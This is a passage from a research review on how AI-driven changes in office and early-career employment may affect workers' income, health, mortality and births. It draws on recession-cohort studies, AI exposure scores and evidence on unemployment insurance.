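The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data that sort conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, into requests to do a task and requests for help with one. Employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by about 10 percent for each additional standard deviation in an occupation's share of requests to do a task. The fall was 4 percent at ages 26 to 30 and smaller still among older workers. A higher share of requests for help had no such link with falling employment.

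### How much of this is AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Their most important caveat is that the gap between the most and least exposed groups at ages 22 to 25 shrinks from 18 percent to 9 percent when they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. In a second sample of firms it shrinks from 19 percent to 6 percent, and the 6 percent gap could be due to chance.

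Adjusting for education may shrink the gap for either of two reasons. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be best at the written, teachable knowledge that a degree provides, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. A gap also appears in occupations with few graduates, where it extends to workers up to age 30, so a problem confined to graduates is unlikely to explain all of it.

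The exposed occupations were also on a different path before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in them rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell back to its old level by November 2022. If the later decline were only the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped there, but it has continued for more than three years, by about another 17 points. Higher interest rates could also explain the decline, but controlling for them barely changes the estimate.

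The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and the main sample includes only firms that stayed with ADP throughout. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed groups of young workers was about 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, perhaps partly because the survey changed how it weights its answers. The 19 percent figure is therefore reasonable evidence about office industries but a poor estimate for the whole country.

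Other studies have found smaller effects. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found a link between AI exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and judged that AI had raised the overall unemployment rate only slightly. Employment fell mainly because fewer people moved straight into a job from outside the workforce, as students might after graduating. People who don't make that move may never appear in the unemployment figures. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, whose work Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result in the payroll records, possibly because Lambert and Schindler used job advertisements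 and online professional profiles.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Layoffs blamed on AI are rising from a low level. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026 and 692,510 in the first eleven months of the year, 41 percent fewer than in the same period of 2025 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They blamed AI for 20,992 of the November cuts and 142,393 of the year-to-date cuts, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). Employers have blamed AI for 214,218 cuts since the firm began tracking it separately in 2023.

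These numbers are small for the American economy: the year's total is lower than the number of jobs that manufacturers alone cut in a typical month after NAFTA. The count is also an unreliable measure of AI's effect on jobs, because it records planned cuts, some of which stretch over years. Procter & Gamble's plan to cut 20 to 30 percent of its product-supply workforce, for example, runs to 2030. Employers also choose which reason to give, and automation may sound better to investors than weak sales.

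The growing range of industries blaming AI for job cuts may matter more than the total. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said consumer-goods makers and insurers now cite AI as well as technology companies, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record and slightly more than in November 2008. Insurance is mostly office work, and some towns depend on it.

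The United States has about 1.5 million fewer office jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). Office employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to hires that employers never made and names AI as a possible cause.

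The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that office work would have kept growing as it did before 2020. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic, so some shortfall would have followed even without AI. The fall in office employment also seems to conflict with the ADP payroll records, where even the occupations most exposed to AI grew. This is probably partly because the ADP sample leaves out firms that closed, and surviving firms tend to grow faster.

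### Worry about AI and measured health

If missing out on office work harms people's health, their mental health would probably suffer years before their death rates changed. Showing this requires measuring symptoms, diagnoses or prescriptions among the same people before and after AI changes their prospects. The Whitehall study made the same kind of comparison for British civil servants facing privatisation. Asking people whether they fear AI is much easier, but a link between that fear and poor mental health would not show which came first, because anxious people may expect the worst from AI.

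*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. It covered attitudes and did not measure health. Only 26 percent of workers valued their job mainly for the pay, while a third valued it mainly for the work itself, 23 percent for the company of other people and 17 percent for the status. When offered a hypothetical guaranteed income in place of their job, 21 percent of office workers and 17 percent of manual workers said they would keep working even if that income were 120 percent of their salary.

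These answers fit the finding that unemployment harms mental health more than the loss of income alone would. They also suggest that office workers have at least as much to lose besides pay. But the respondents had jobs and were imagining leaving by choice, which is very different from being laid off. Workers who cared most about status would have left for the least money, a median of 60 percent of their salary, and 55 percent of them planned to start a business or look for other work. They might find the loss much harder if AI had also taken the jobs they planned to move to.

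Jacobs also found that people who thought AI was likely to automate their job would accept slightly less money to leave it. They may already have begun to detach from the work, or they may be pessimists who would settle for less anyway. Jacobs notes that the survey results fit both explanations.

### Leaving school in a recession

Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports that generative AI has made finding work about as hard for some recent graduates, especially in computer science, as it is for people who graduate into a major recession. Researchers have followed people who graduated into major recessions for more than thirty years.

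Schwandt and von Wachter (2020), in *Socio-Economic Decline and Death*, studied Americans born from 1960 to 1967, who mostly started work shortly before, during or after the deep recession of 1982. Unemployment rose much more in some states than in others, so they could compare people of the same age who faced different job markets. Schwandt notes in a Stanford policy brief that most earlier studies had covered only college graduates.

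The comparison has two obstacles. Death certificates give a person's state and year of birth but not when or where they left school. People also respond to a recession by studying for longer or moving away, and those who do so may be healthier than those who don't. Schwandt and von Wachter solved both problems by calculating the unemployment rate that each group would have met if it had studied and moved in the usual way:

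U = Σ_A e_A × Σ_s (m_As × u_s,A)

Here e_A is the share of the group that would normally finish education at age A, m_As is the share that would normally live in state s at age A, and u_s,A is unemployment in that state in the year the group reached that age.

Suppose that 60 percent of the people born in an invented state in 1964 finish school at 18 and 40 percent at 22. At both ages, 90 percent live in their home state and 10 percent in the state next door. Between 1982 and 1986, unemployment fell from 12 to 8 percent at home and from 8 to 6 percent next door. The group's weighted average unemployment rate is 0.6 × (0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 8) + 0.4 × (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6), or about 10.1 percent. Someone who stays in college to avoid the recession doesn't change this figure.

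The table shows what followed when the rate was one percentage point higher.

| Stage of life | Earnings | Family | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| First years of work | 2.5–4% lower | Little change at first | At 19–20, 0.2 fewer a year per 10,000 people, because of fewer accidents |
| Mid-twenties to mid-thirties | Gap mostly closes | Slightly more marriages and children at home, then more divorces | No clear change |
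| Late thirties to 50 | About 1% lower again | Fewer marriages, more divorces, fewer people with children at home | Rising to 1 more a year per 10,000 people at 49 |

The extra deaths in middle age came from heart disease, liver disease, lung cancer and drug overdoses. Suicides and deaths from other cancers did not rise. Most of the causes that rose are closely tied to smoking, drinking and diet, which suggests that the damage built up through habits over many years.

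Unemployment was 3.9 points higher for people who left school in 1982. Schwandt and von Wachter estimate that this shortened the group's lives by six to nine months, assuming that the effect on mortality is lifelong. That is plausible because the effect was still growing at 49, when the data end. If the extra deaths stopped at that age, the loss would be only 0.6 months.

The results held after controlling for current unemployment, the decline of local manufacturing and regional trends, so it is less likely that they arose simply because these young people came from states that stayed poor. Like other regional estimates, they leave out any harm from the 1982 recession that was common to young people in all states. These people also grew up when smoking was more common and reached middle age during the opioid epidemic, so the same setback today might cause fewer deaths, or deaths from other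 causes.

### Why a temporary setback leaves lasting damage

Lower unemployment a few years later did not undo the harm. Schwandt and von Wachter suggest that people who start in worse jobs build fewer valuable skills, which leaves them more vulnerable to job loss in middle age. Failing health and divorce may then reduce their earnings further.

They compared the deaths with a model by Adriana Lleras-Muney and a co-author in which each person has a stock of health. Spending on health adds to the stock, ageing wears it down faster each year, and a person dies when it falls below a threshold. At 25 nearly everyone is far above the threshold, so a slightly smaller stock kills almost nobody. By 45 many more people are close to it. If people spend less on health for only a few years, the percentage gap between their death rate and that of luckier people shrinks with age. If they spend less permanently,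 the gap widens and then narrows.

The estimated deaths resemble what a permanent 1 percent cut in health spending would produce, and the lasting fall in earnings was about that size. This does not prove that lower earnings caused the deaths, because stress, divorce or heavier drinking that began in those years could produce a similar pattern.

### Women who were in their early twenties when unemployment rose

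The effects of a bad start in the job market appear much sooner in births than in deaths. *Short and Long-Term Effects of Unemployment on Fertility* (Currie and Schwandt 2015, a working-paper version of an article published in 2014) uses about 140 million American birth records from 1975 to 2010. The records list the mother's own state and year of birth, so the researchers could follow the same groups of women wherever they moved. They counted conceptions that led to a live birth and compared them with the unemployment each group had experienced at different ages. For women born from 1961 to 1970, they could count births up to age 40.

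Each percentage point of extra unemployment when women were aged 20 to 24 meant about 6 fewer conceptions per 1,000 women during those years. By age 40, the gap had grown to 14.2 per 1,000 women, against an average of 1,916, which suggests that the women had not simply postponed having children. Unemployment in a woman's teens also reduced births before 25, but those women later made up most of the difference. Unemployment after 24 had no clear lasting effect.

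Most of the shortfall came from women who had no children by 40. For each extra percentage point of unemployment, about 5 more women in every 1,000 were childless at that age, on top of the usual 184. Mothers in the study averaged 2.35 conceptions, so 5.1 fewer mothers would account for about 12 of the 14.2 missing conceptions. The share of women who had never married by 40 also rose by about half a percentage point. Currie and Schwandt suggest that men who start work in a recession lose income for so long that women are less willing to marry them.

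The effect is small for each woman but adds up across a country. Currie and Schwandt projected that the Great Recession would eventually reduce births among women then aged 20 to 24 by about 427,000, or 2.4 percent, and leave about 151,000 more of them childless. The oldest of these women turned 40 in 2024, so researchers can only now begin to check the projection.

Schwandt and von Wachter find a similar shortfall in middle age, with 0.011 fewer children at home per person for each point of unemployment, compared with Currie and Schwandt's 0.014 fewer births per woman. But Schwandt and von Wachter count only children who still live with the parent, so they can't distinguish a child who has moved out from one who was never born. The two studies share an author and cover many of the same people, so they don't independently confirm the shortfall. They also disagree about the twenties, when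 Schwandt and von Wachter find slightly more children at home and Currie and Schwandt find fewer births, so the lasting shortfall is better supported than an effect at those ages.

### Where the comparison with recessions fails

For people who started work in a recession, most of the early loss in pay disappeared within about ten years because employers started hiring again, but the damage returned in middle age. The gap in AI-exposed occupations has widened for more than three years while the economy grew. If it never closes, people entering work now may not get those years of recovery, and the estimates from recessions would be too low. But students have more reason to train for other work when a change is lasting than when a downturn will soon end.

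A recession also affects nearly every kind of work, whereas employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the less exposed occupations has grown by 10 percent. That growth made up for most of the jobs lost in exposed occupations, so the age group's total employment is only about 2 percent lower. Many young people who would have become programmers or customer-service agents may be working in other occupations. The effects on their health and families probably depend mainly on how much less those jobs pay and whether they lead to better ones, and the employment figures don't measure either.

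The older results cover people at every level of education, while AI has so far reduced hiring mainly in occupations that employ many graduates. Schwandt and von Wachter could not estimate deaths separately for graduates, because death certificates did not record education before 1989 and recorded it poorly afterwards. Their other results suggest that a degree protects people only partly. People who graduated in a recession lost less pay than people with less schooling, but they still earned less at 50 than other graduates. They also had fewer children in the long run, though their marriages lasted as well as other graduates'.

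Men tend to lose more jobs than women in recessions, which is part of Currie and Schwandt's explanation for the missing marriages. But women work in more AI-exposed occupations than men at every age, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a steeper fall in employment among young women. The Austrian and Finnish closures, which lowered births among skilled or educated women, are probably a better guide to how AI will affect births than the American factory losses that raised them. But the Austrian and Finnish women had already started their careers, and nobody yet knows whether women who cannot start one will wait as long to have children.

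Any effect on births could begin to show before 2030, since more than half of the shortfall in Currie and Schwandt's study had appeared by age 25. Any effect on deaths would take much longer to show, because the recession cohorts began to die in greater numbers only in their late 30s, and someone who was 22 in 2024 will reach that age in about 2040.

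## Which findings would carry over to office workers displaced by AI

Most of the people in the mortality studies were men without degrees who worked in manufacturing or coal mining. Office workers are healthier, better educated and better paid, which should make losing a job less dangerous for them. How much those advantages would protect them depends mainly on whether AI leaves them other work to move into.

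### The case for optimism

The Economic Innovation Group compared the American workers most exposed to Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007 with workers in occupations where AI could halve the time needed for at least half of the tasks.

| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | Most exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers | 5% | 27% |
| High-school education or less | More than half | 17% |
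| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| Among the best-paid third of workers | About a third | 43% |
| Exposure of the ten hardest-hit commuting zones, relative to the average zone | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |

In the China shock, low-wage workers in the exposed industries lost about 1.2 times their initial annual earnings over 16 years relative to similar workers elsewhere, while the best-paid third lost essentially nothing. The better-paid workers moved to other firms and industries before the mass layoffs, but the low-paid tended to stay until the layoffs came. The researchers add that places with educated populations recover faster from a shock, and that the places most exposed to AI have far more graduates than average.

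If extra deaths follow lost earnings, as they partly did in Pennsylvania, AI should cause fewer deaths per lost job than Chinese imports did. But the best-paid workers escaped the China shock because employers in other industries still needed their skills. In *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'*, David Autor, who helped to name the China shock, tells Gardels that Chinese competition wiped out entire industries, whereas AI will change tasks without putting industries out of business. That could make it harder for the best-paid workers to find the same work in another industry. In 2003 an accountant at a failing furniture maker could do the same job for a hospital, but if AI can do the accounts, the hospital doesn't need the accountant either.

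A high salary also protects workers less than it appears to. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites one study in which displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20 percent of their wages and high-school dropouts only 3 percent, and another in which more educated workers lost less. High pay can reflect skills that many employers want, but it can also depend on one employer or on a skill that is about to lose its market value, as it did for American coal workers, who earned about $92,000 a year.

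Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that cheap Chinese parts helped to raise the real output of American manufacturing by 50 percent between 2001 and 2024, and that AI will likewise create more jobs than it destroys (reported in Rogelberg, 2026, *‘The gains will be substantial’*). He may be right about AI, but deaths rose in the exposed regions during the same years that manufacturing output grew, so growth alone is no reason to expect displaced workers to stay healthy.

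### Speed, scale and places to go

Scale is the weakest part of the case for optimism. About 6 million Americans worked in the industries most exposed to trade with China, and estimates of the jobs lost range from 1 to 2 million. If workers exposed to AI, a larger group, lost jobs at the same rate, roughly 6 to 11 million jobs would disappear. Nobody knows whether the rate would be similar, because many exposed jobs may change without disappearing. But office work accounts for 61 percent of American employment, according to *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), while manufacturing accounted for 19 percent when NAFTA began.

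AI could also displace workers faster than NAFTA did, since NAFTA's tariffs came down over 10 to 15 years. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of projects the best agent completed to an acceptable standard rose from 2.5 to 15.8 percent in under eight months. Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean AI could take over a whole profession. Employers also adopt technology more slowly than it improves, and so far the clearest sign of AI in employment records is weaker hiring of people in their early twenties.

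The Economic Innovation Group thinks AI is unlikely to cause a shock that is both fast and huge, because replacing millions of workers would take computing hardware that is slow and expensive to build. Interest-rate cuts would also work better against a national slump than a regional one, and rapid growth would raise demand for other kinds of work. Rate cuts can revive demand for workers in general, but not for a skill that AI supplies more cheaply.

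A shock that reached every region would leave workers with no unaffected place to move to. Losing that option would matter less than one might expect, because few workers moved after the China shock, and coal workers who had to change industry did no better by moving away.

Researchers don't agree that the shock would be so widespread. Angelo (2026), in *The China shock hollowed out factory towns*, describes an index by Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University that puts 9.3 million American jobs at risk. In his index, 14 metropolitan areas built on knowledge work, including San Jose, Seattle and Boston, face 3.6 times the job losses of more traditional manufacturing areas. Both findings can be right, because nearly every town has some work that AI could speed up, so exposure looks evenly spread, whereas an index of lost jobs depends on assumptions about which occupations would shrink. Those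 14 areas also have many other employers, unlike a mining county.

Autor expects the effects to be diffuse. He says millions of clerical jobs have already gone without anyone talking of a shock: "There is no clerical capital of America to see it disappear." This is good evidence that the losses were spread out but only weak evidence that they were harmless, because studies that compare places would probably have missed any harm.

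### Are the exposure scores out of date?

The Economic Innovation Group's AI exposure figures use scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, first produced in 2023. People and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, judged which tasks AI could speed up. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, note that policy research still relies on these scores, although the scores describe what one generation of models could do. They also cite a test in which three newer models followed the original instructions and gave average scores that differed by a factor of 3.6, so a score depends partly on which model does the rating.

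One would expect scores from the GPT-4 period to be too low. The same MIT team that re-estimated them argues in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) that AI agents may now be able to do some tasks directly that once needed custom software. The new scores support this only in part. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven newer models rate 18,796 tasks. A task scores 1 if an AI system on its own could halve the time it takes, 0 if AI could not, and δ if AI would need extra software or the ability to interpret images. An occupation's exposure is

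ε = Σ_i (π_i × β_i)

where π_i is the share of working time that task i takes and β_i is its score. The usual choice for δ is 0.5. Suppose a clerk spends 40 percent of the week on tasks that AI could speed up alone and another 40 percent on tasks that need extra software. The clerk's exposure is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.6. If δ is 0, it is 0.4, and the clerk no longer counts among workers with exposure above one half.

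The table gives the number of American workers above that line, in millions. The last column uses new scores that the researchers adjusted to match how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

| Value of δ | 2023 scores | 2026 scores | 2026 scores, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The 2023 scores understate what AI can do unaided, but they also gave credit for much software that the newer models rated as insufficient. The new ratings may also lag behind the best systems, because they come from fairly small models rating what a leading system could do.

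The re-estimate also changes which workers count as exposed. In the version fitted to Claude use, paralegals' exposure score rises from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts' from 0.50 to 0.89, while court reporters' falls from 0.96 to 0.21. Among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, the share scoring above 0.5 falls from 4.7 to 0.5 percent, and among the highest-paid fifth it rises from 34.2 to 38.4 percent. Some of this shift reflects who uses Claude. But if the re-estimate is right, exposure is even more concentrated among well-paid people than the optimists assume.

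### Who has the least room to adapt

Manning and Aguirre scored 356 American occupations on four characteristics that affect how well workers recover from losing a job: savings, transferable skills, the population density of their local job market, and age, with workers aged 55 and over counted as less adaptable. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most AI-exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median, but 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter.

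Most of those 6.1 million do clerical and administrative work, and 86 percent are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The group includes 2.5 million office clerks, 1.7 million secretaries and administrative assistants, and nearly a million receptionists. The group's share of employment is highest in small college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie in Wyoming and Springfield in Illinois, where it reaches at most 6.9 percent, compared with 3.9 percent nationally.

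Older clerical workers are probably the most vulnerable. After the Great Recession, Americans aged 55 to 64 who had lost a job were about 16 percentage points less likely to be working again than those aged 35 to 44. Another study that Manning and Aguirre cite found lasting symptoms of depression among older workers who lost their jobs, but only if they had below-median wealth. Pensions and Medicare may have protected the Pennsylvania men displaced after 60, but a secretary who loses her job at 54 would have to wait about a decade for them.

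This picture could be wrong in two ways. The new exposure scores fall especially far for office and administrative support, so AI may threaten clerical jobs less than the 2023 scores imply. The 26.5 million who seem well placed may also be less safe than they look. Manning and colleagues warn that their evidence comes mostly from local layoffs, in which related occupations stayed stable. Software developers, lawyers and financial managers all score well, partly because they could move into related professions. If AI reduced demand in those professions at the same time, their transferable skills would help them less.

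Murugan and colleagues find that women are more exposed to AI than men in 126 of 138 countries, mainly because more of them do office and sales work. Judging by the Swedish and Finnish closures, a shock that falls more on women might cause fewer deaths than one that falls on men, though women might still experience the rise in suicides and alcohol-related deaths found in Sweden.

### What a two-point fall in employment might do to deaths

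If AI lowered the American employment-to-population ratio by two percentage points, 5.4 million fewer of the roughly 270 million people aged 16 and over would be in work. Roughly 3 million Americans die each year. The table applies two of the estimates from Finkelstein and colleagues to this scenario, with ranges that allow only for statistical error.

| Estimate | Change in deaths per point | Change for two points | Deaths a year | Range |
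|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses from NAFTA, mostly in factories | +1.44% | +2.9% | 86,000 more | 21,000 to 152,000 more |
| Losses outside manufacturing in the Great Recession | −1.1% | −2.2% | 66,000 fewer | 42,000 to 90,000 fewer |

Most office workers are employed outside manufacturing, so the split between factory jobs and other jobs, taken literally, predicts that displacing them with AI would save lives.

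Both rows are relative effects, not forecasts. Scaling them up assumes that the shock had no nationwide effect. For a shock as evenly spread as the one the Economic Innovation Group expects, the nationwide effect might be almost the entire effect.

Recessions also seem to save lives partly by making the air cleaner, which AI displacement might not do. An employer that replaces staff with AI expects to produce at least as much as before, and the data centres that run the AI need electricity, some of which comes from burning gas or coal. Having fewer commuters would reduce pollution a little. The Economic Innovation Group expects that large job losses from AI would come with rapid economic growth. If so, there would be less reason to worry about workers' incomes, but a fall in deaths would also be less likely.

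If cleaner air explains a fifth of the fall in deaths, the lowest share that seems reasonable, about 53,000 of the 66,000 avoided deaths would remain, and what prevented them is not established. If it explains the whole fall, none would remain.

The estimate of 86,000 extra deaths is just as hard to apply to office workers. Those deaths followed the loss of factory jobs that paid far more than the alternatives, in towns where other people depended on those wages. Autor also notes that many firms will see AI as a productivity gain, whereas Chinese competition only hurt them. A town whose insurer lays off half its staff but stays in business probably keeps more of its tax revenue than a town whose factory shuts.

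Studies of individuals, which don't rely on comparing places, give a third estimate of extra deaths. Applied to a fairly healthy group, the percentage rise in deaths found among Danish men would mean about 18 extra deaths per 10,000 people over four years. If 5.4 million people were displaced, that would be about 2,400 extra deaths a year.

Many displaced workers find new jobs, so it takes more than 5.4 million layoffs to lower employment by 5.4 million. Finkelstein and colleagues use an estimate that displacing an extra 1 percent of workers lowers the employment ratio by only 0.1 points. By that estimate, a two-point fall would require employers to displace a fifth of the workforce, about 32 million people, and would mean about 14,000 extra deaths a year. This calculation leaves out partners, parents and neighbours, and it applies a result for men to a group that would include many women.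 It is still the most defensible of the three estimates of the direct harm, and it is much smaller than either regional figure.

### Births, by who loses the work

For births, the sign depends on whose work disappears.

- **Men in their twenties and thirties.** American import competition suggests fewer marriages and fewer births, with a larger share of children born to single mothers.
- **Women in clerical and other lower-paid jobs.** Births might rise a little, as they did when American women lost factory jobs and among unmarried Danish textile workers. Many clerical workers are too old for this to matter.
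- **Women in skilled or professional jobs.** Austrian and Finnish plant closures suggest fewer births.
- **Young women who never get a first job in their field.** The American recession cohorts suggest fewer births by 40 and more women without children.

These effects cannot simply be added together. Births rise after women lose factory jobs because they then give up less pay by having a child, but this has to outweigh the effect of their lost income, which is more likely if the partner's job is safe. If both partners are office workers, both jobs could be at risk, and then neither could rely on the other's income. AI might also lower women's pay relative to men's. Gary Becker's theory would then predict more marriages, while William Julius Wilson's would predict more only if men's jobs became more secure.

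Like the death estimates, the birth estimates mostly compare harder-hit regions with less affected ones, so they would miss the effect if worry about AI made couples everywhere postpone children. Births seem more likely to fall than rise, because the displacement would be concentrated among educated workers and entry-level workers. Part of the fall would come from couples delaying children.

### Ranking the findings

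The table orders the main findings by how likely they are to hold for office workers.

| Finding | Would it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a job, or expecting to, harms mental health | Very likely | British civil servants showed it, and lost pay explains little of it |
| A bad start at work lowers later earnings and leaves more people childless | Likely | The evidence covers all kinds of work, and AI already seems to be reducing hiring of beginners |
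| Displaced workers die at higher rates | Likely, with fewer extra deaths | It happened under several health systems, but office workers start out healthier |
| Skilled women who lose jobs have fewer children | Fairly likely | The Austrian and Finnish women resemble those at risk, though their benefits are more generous than American ones |
| Marriages and births fall when men lose work | Uncertain | The trade shock fell mainly on men, and AI may fall more on women |
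| Overdose deaths rise | Uncertain | The size depends on which drugs are for sale at the time |
| Deaths rise across a whole region | Unlikely unless job losses cluster | It followed the loss of unusually well-paid work in places with few alternatives |
| Deaths fall, as in recessions | Least likely | Output would have to fall, and AI should raise it |

Job loss could harm mental health less if joblessness became common. Chan and colleagues find that unemployment hurts more where people strongly expect one another to work, and they think those expectations will last longest if AI displaces some workers and spares others. An uneven shock could therefore be worse for each person who loses a job than one that reached nearly everyone.

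It is hardest to judge whether the finding on displaced workers' deaths would carry over to office workers. It would be more likely to if AI lowered pay across whole professions, because displaced workers would then be unable to regain their old pay, and regaining it seems to have protected men in Pennsylvania. It would be less likely to if most employers shrank by not replacing people who leave, as in the Swedish occupations whose gradual decline raised deaths only slightly.

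Whether the regional findings carry over depends on where the job losses fall. If Chakravorti's map is right and a few cities lose a large share of their best-paid jobs, the cafés, shops and schools there could suffer much as they did in Appalachia. Deaths might then rise among people who had never worked in an office.

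## Policies that protect income and health insurance

If lost pay and lost insurance cause some of the deaths after layoffs, replacing them should prevent some. Good health in places with generous support doesn't prove this, because nobody can observe the same people without the support. This limits what we can learn from the fall in East German death rates while large amounts of western money arrived, or from the rise in births among unmarried Danish textile workers whose benefits made up their lost pay. A convincing study needs a credible comparison group, such as people who only just missed qualifying, and a measured effect on health, deaths or births. An effect on earnings isn't enough, because a policy can raise earnings without preventing harm that has other causes.

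*The Health Effects of US Unemployment Insurance Policy* covers 16,108 Americans who were 50 to 65 when the study began. People in states with higher unemployment benefits had less heart disease. That link disappeared when the researchers compared each state only with itself as its benefits changed, so the states with higher benefits were healthier for other reasons.

### Unemployment benefits and suicide

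US states cap weekly unemployment benefits and raise those caps at different times, so researchers can test whether job losses do less harm when benefits are higher.

Cylus, Glymour and Avendano (2014), in *Do Generous Unemployment Benefit Programs Reduce Suicide Rates?*, used suicides among working-age adults from 1968 to 2008. Their estimates imply that each percentage-point rise in a state's unemployment rate changes the yearly suicide rate per 100,000 people by

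0.18 − 0.57 × ln(B / 7,700)

The most a worker could collect in unemployment benefits over a full claim was typically $7,700 in 1999 dollars. At that level, a one-point rise in the unemployment rate adds 0.18 suicides per 100,000 people. With benefits 10 percent higher, it adds about 0.13. Cylus and colleagues call this effect of benefits small because the average suicide rate was 20 per 100,000. The effect also disappeared when they modeled unemployment as raising suicides by a percentage instead of a fixed number.

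*The Mitigating Effects of Unemployment Insurance on Short-Run Mortality* (Hill, Regmi and Swensen, 2026) uses the timing of mass layoffs rather than unemployment because poor health can also raise unemployment. It counts a mass layoff when at least 50 workers from one employer claim unemployment benefits within five weeks, and tracks deaths at ages 25 to 54 by county and quarter from 1995 to 2010.

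Hill and colleagues found that suicides rose by 0.23 per 100,000 people, or 6 percent, in the quarter after a layoff. Suicides had not risen beforehand, and the increase did not last into later quarters. Each extra $100 in a state's maximum weekly unemployment benefit reduced the increase by 0.06 per 100,000, or about one-fourth. The study compared counties within the same state and year, so other policies that a state adopted that year are unlikely to explain the result.

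The size of the effect is harder to believe. Mass layoffs put an average of 94 in every 100,000 residents out of work each quarter. If all the extra suicides were among those workers, about 24 in every 10,000 of them would have died within three months. By comparison, Finnish men whose plants closed had 14 extra deaths per 10,000 from all causes over five years. The figure of 24 may be too high, since some of the suicides could have been among relatives and neighbours, and the average of 94 could include quarters with no layoffs.

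The 0.23 may instead be the rise in a state that paid no benefits, rather than in a typical county, because the equation in the paper appears to measure benefits from zero. At the average maximum of $356 a week, the rise would then be 0.23 − 0.06 × 3.56, or about 0.02, which would mean existing benefits already prevented most of the harm. On either reading, higher benefits go with fewer suicides after layoffs, so that is the more reliable finding.

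Hill and colleagues found no clear effect of layoffs or benefits on overdoses. Wu and Evangelist, whose study they discuss, used yearly data and found that benefits reduced opioid deaths. Yearly data may be better at capturing these deaths, because addiction may take more than three months to kill, but Wu and Evangelist could not rule out that other changes in the same state and year explained their result.

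Not all the suicide evidence agrees. *States COVID-19 Policy Contexts and Suicide Rates Among US Working-Age Adults* found no link between states' economic support and suicide over the pandemic as a whole. Federal payments went to people in every state at the time, so differences in state support may have mattered less.

Evidence on births is more limited. Hill and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jason Lindo, Regmi and Swensen, which found that more generous benefits reduced the effects of job loss on divorce and fertility.

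### Brazilian men who just qualified

In Brazil, workers who have claimed unemployment insurance can claim again only if at least 16 months separate the two layoffs. Amorim, Britto and colleagues (2024), in *Job Loss, Unemployment Insurance, and Health*, compared men whose second layoff came up to 60 days before that limit with men whose second layoff came up to 60 days after it. Few people can control the date of their layoff that precisely, so the two groups should be otherwise alike.

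Over eight years, men who lost jobs in mass layoffs were 23 percent more likely to die than similar men who didn't. Accidents and assaults accounted for about half of the increase. Women's health did not clearly change.

Benefits lasted three to five months and replaced about 80 percent of pay. Among men aged 35 and over, qualifying for them cut hospital stays for injuries by 60 percent in the first year, or by 11 stays per 10,000 men. It had no effect on stays for illness. Among men of all ages, those who qualified had 24 percent fewer deaths from injuries, but that estimate is only borderline statistically significant.

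The 60 percent figure is probably too high. Qualifying raised the chance of receiving benefits by 58 percentage points, so 11 fewer hospital stays for injury per 10,000 men who qualified implies about 19 fewer per 10,000 who received the money because of the rule. The usual rate was 18 per 10,000, so unless those men were unusually accident-prone, benefits would have had to prevent every such stay. Injuries among younger men rose slightly, though not clearly, and there was no effect when all ages were combined.

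Benefits may also protect children. Cellini, Menezes and Koppensteiner (2024) found that Brazilian single mothers who lost a job during pregnancy had lighter babies, and that unemployment insurance reduced the harm, especially for lower earners.

### Minimum wages and tax credits

The United States also raises the incomes of low-paid workers through minimum wages and the earned income tax credit, a refund that goes mainly to low earners with children. In *Can Labor Market Policies Reduce Deaths of Despair?*, Dow, Godøy and colleagues (2020) studied deaths at ages 18 to 64 from 1999 to 2017, as states changed both policies at different times.

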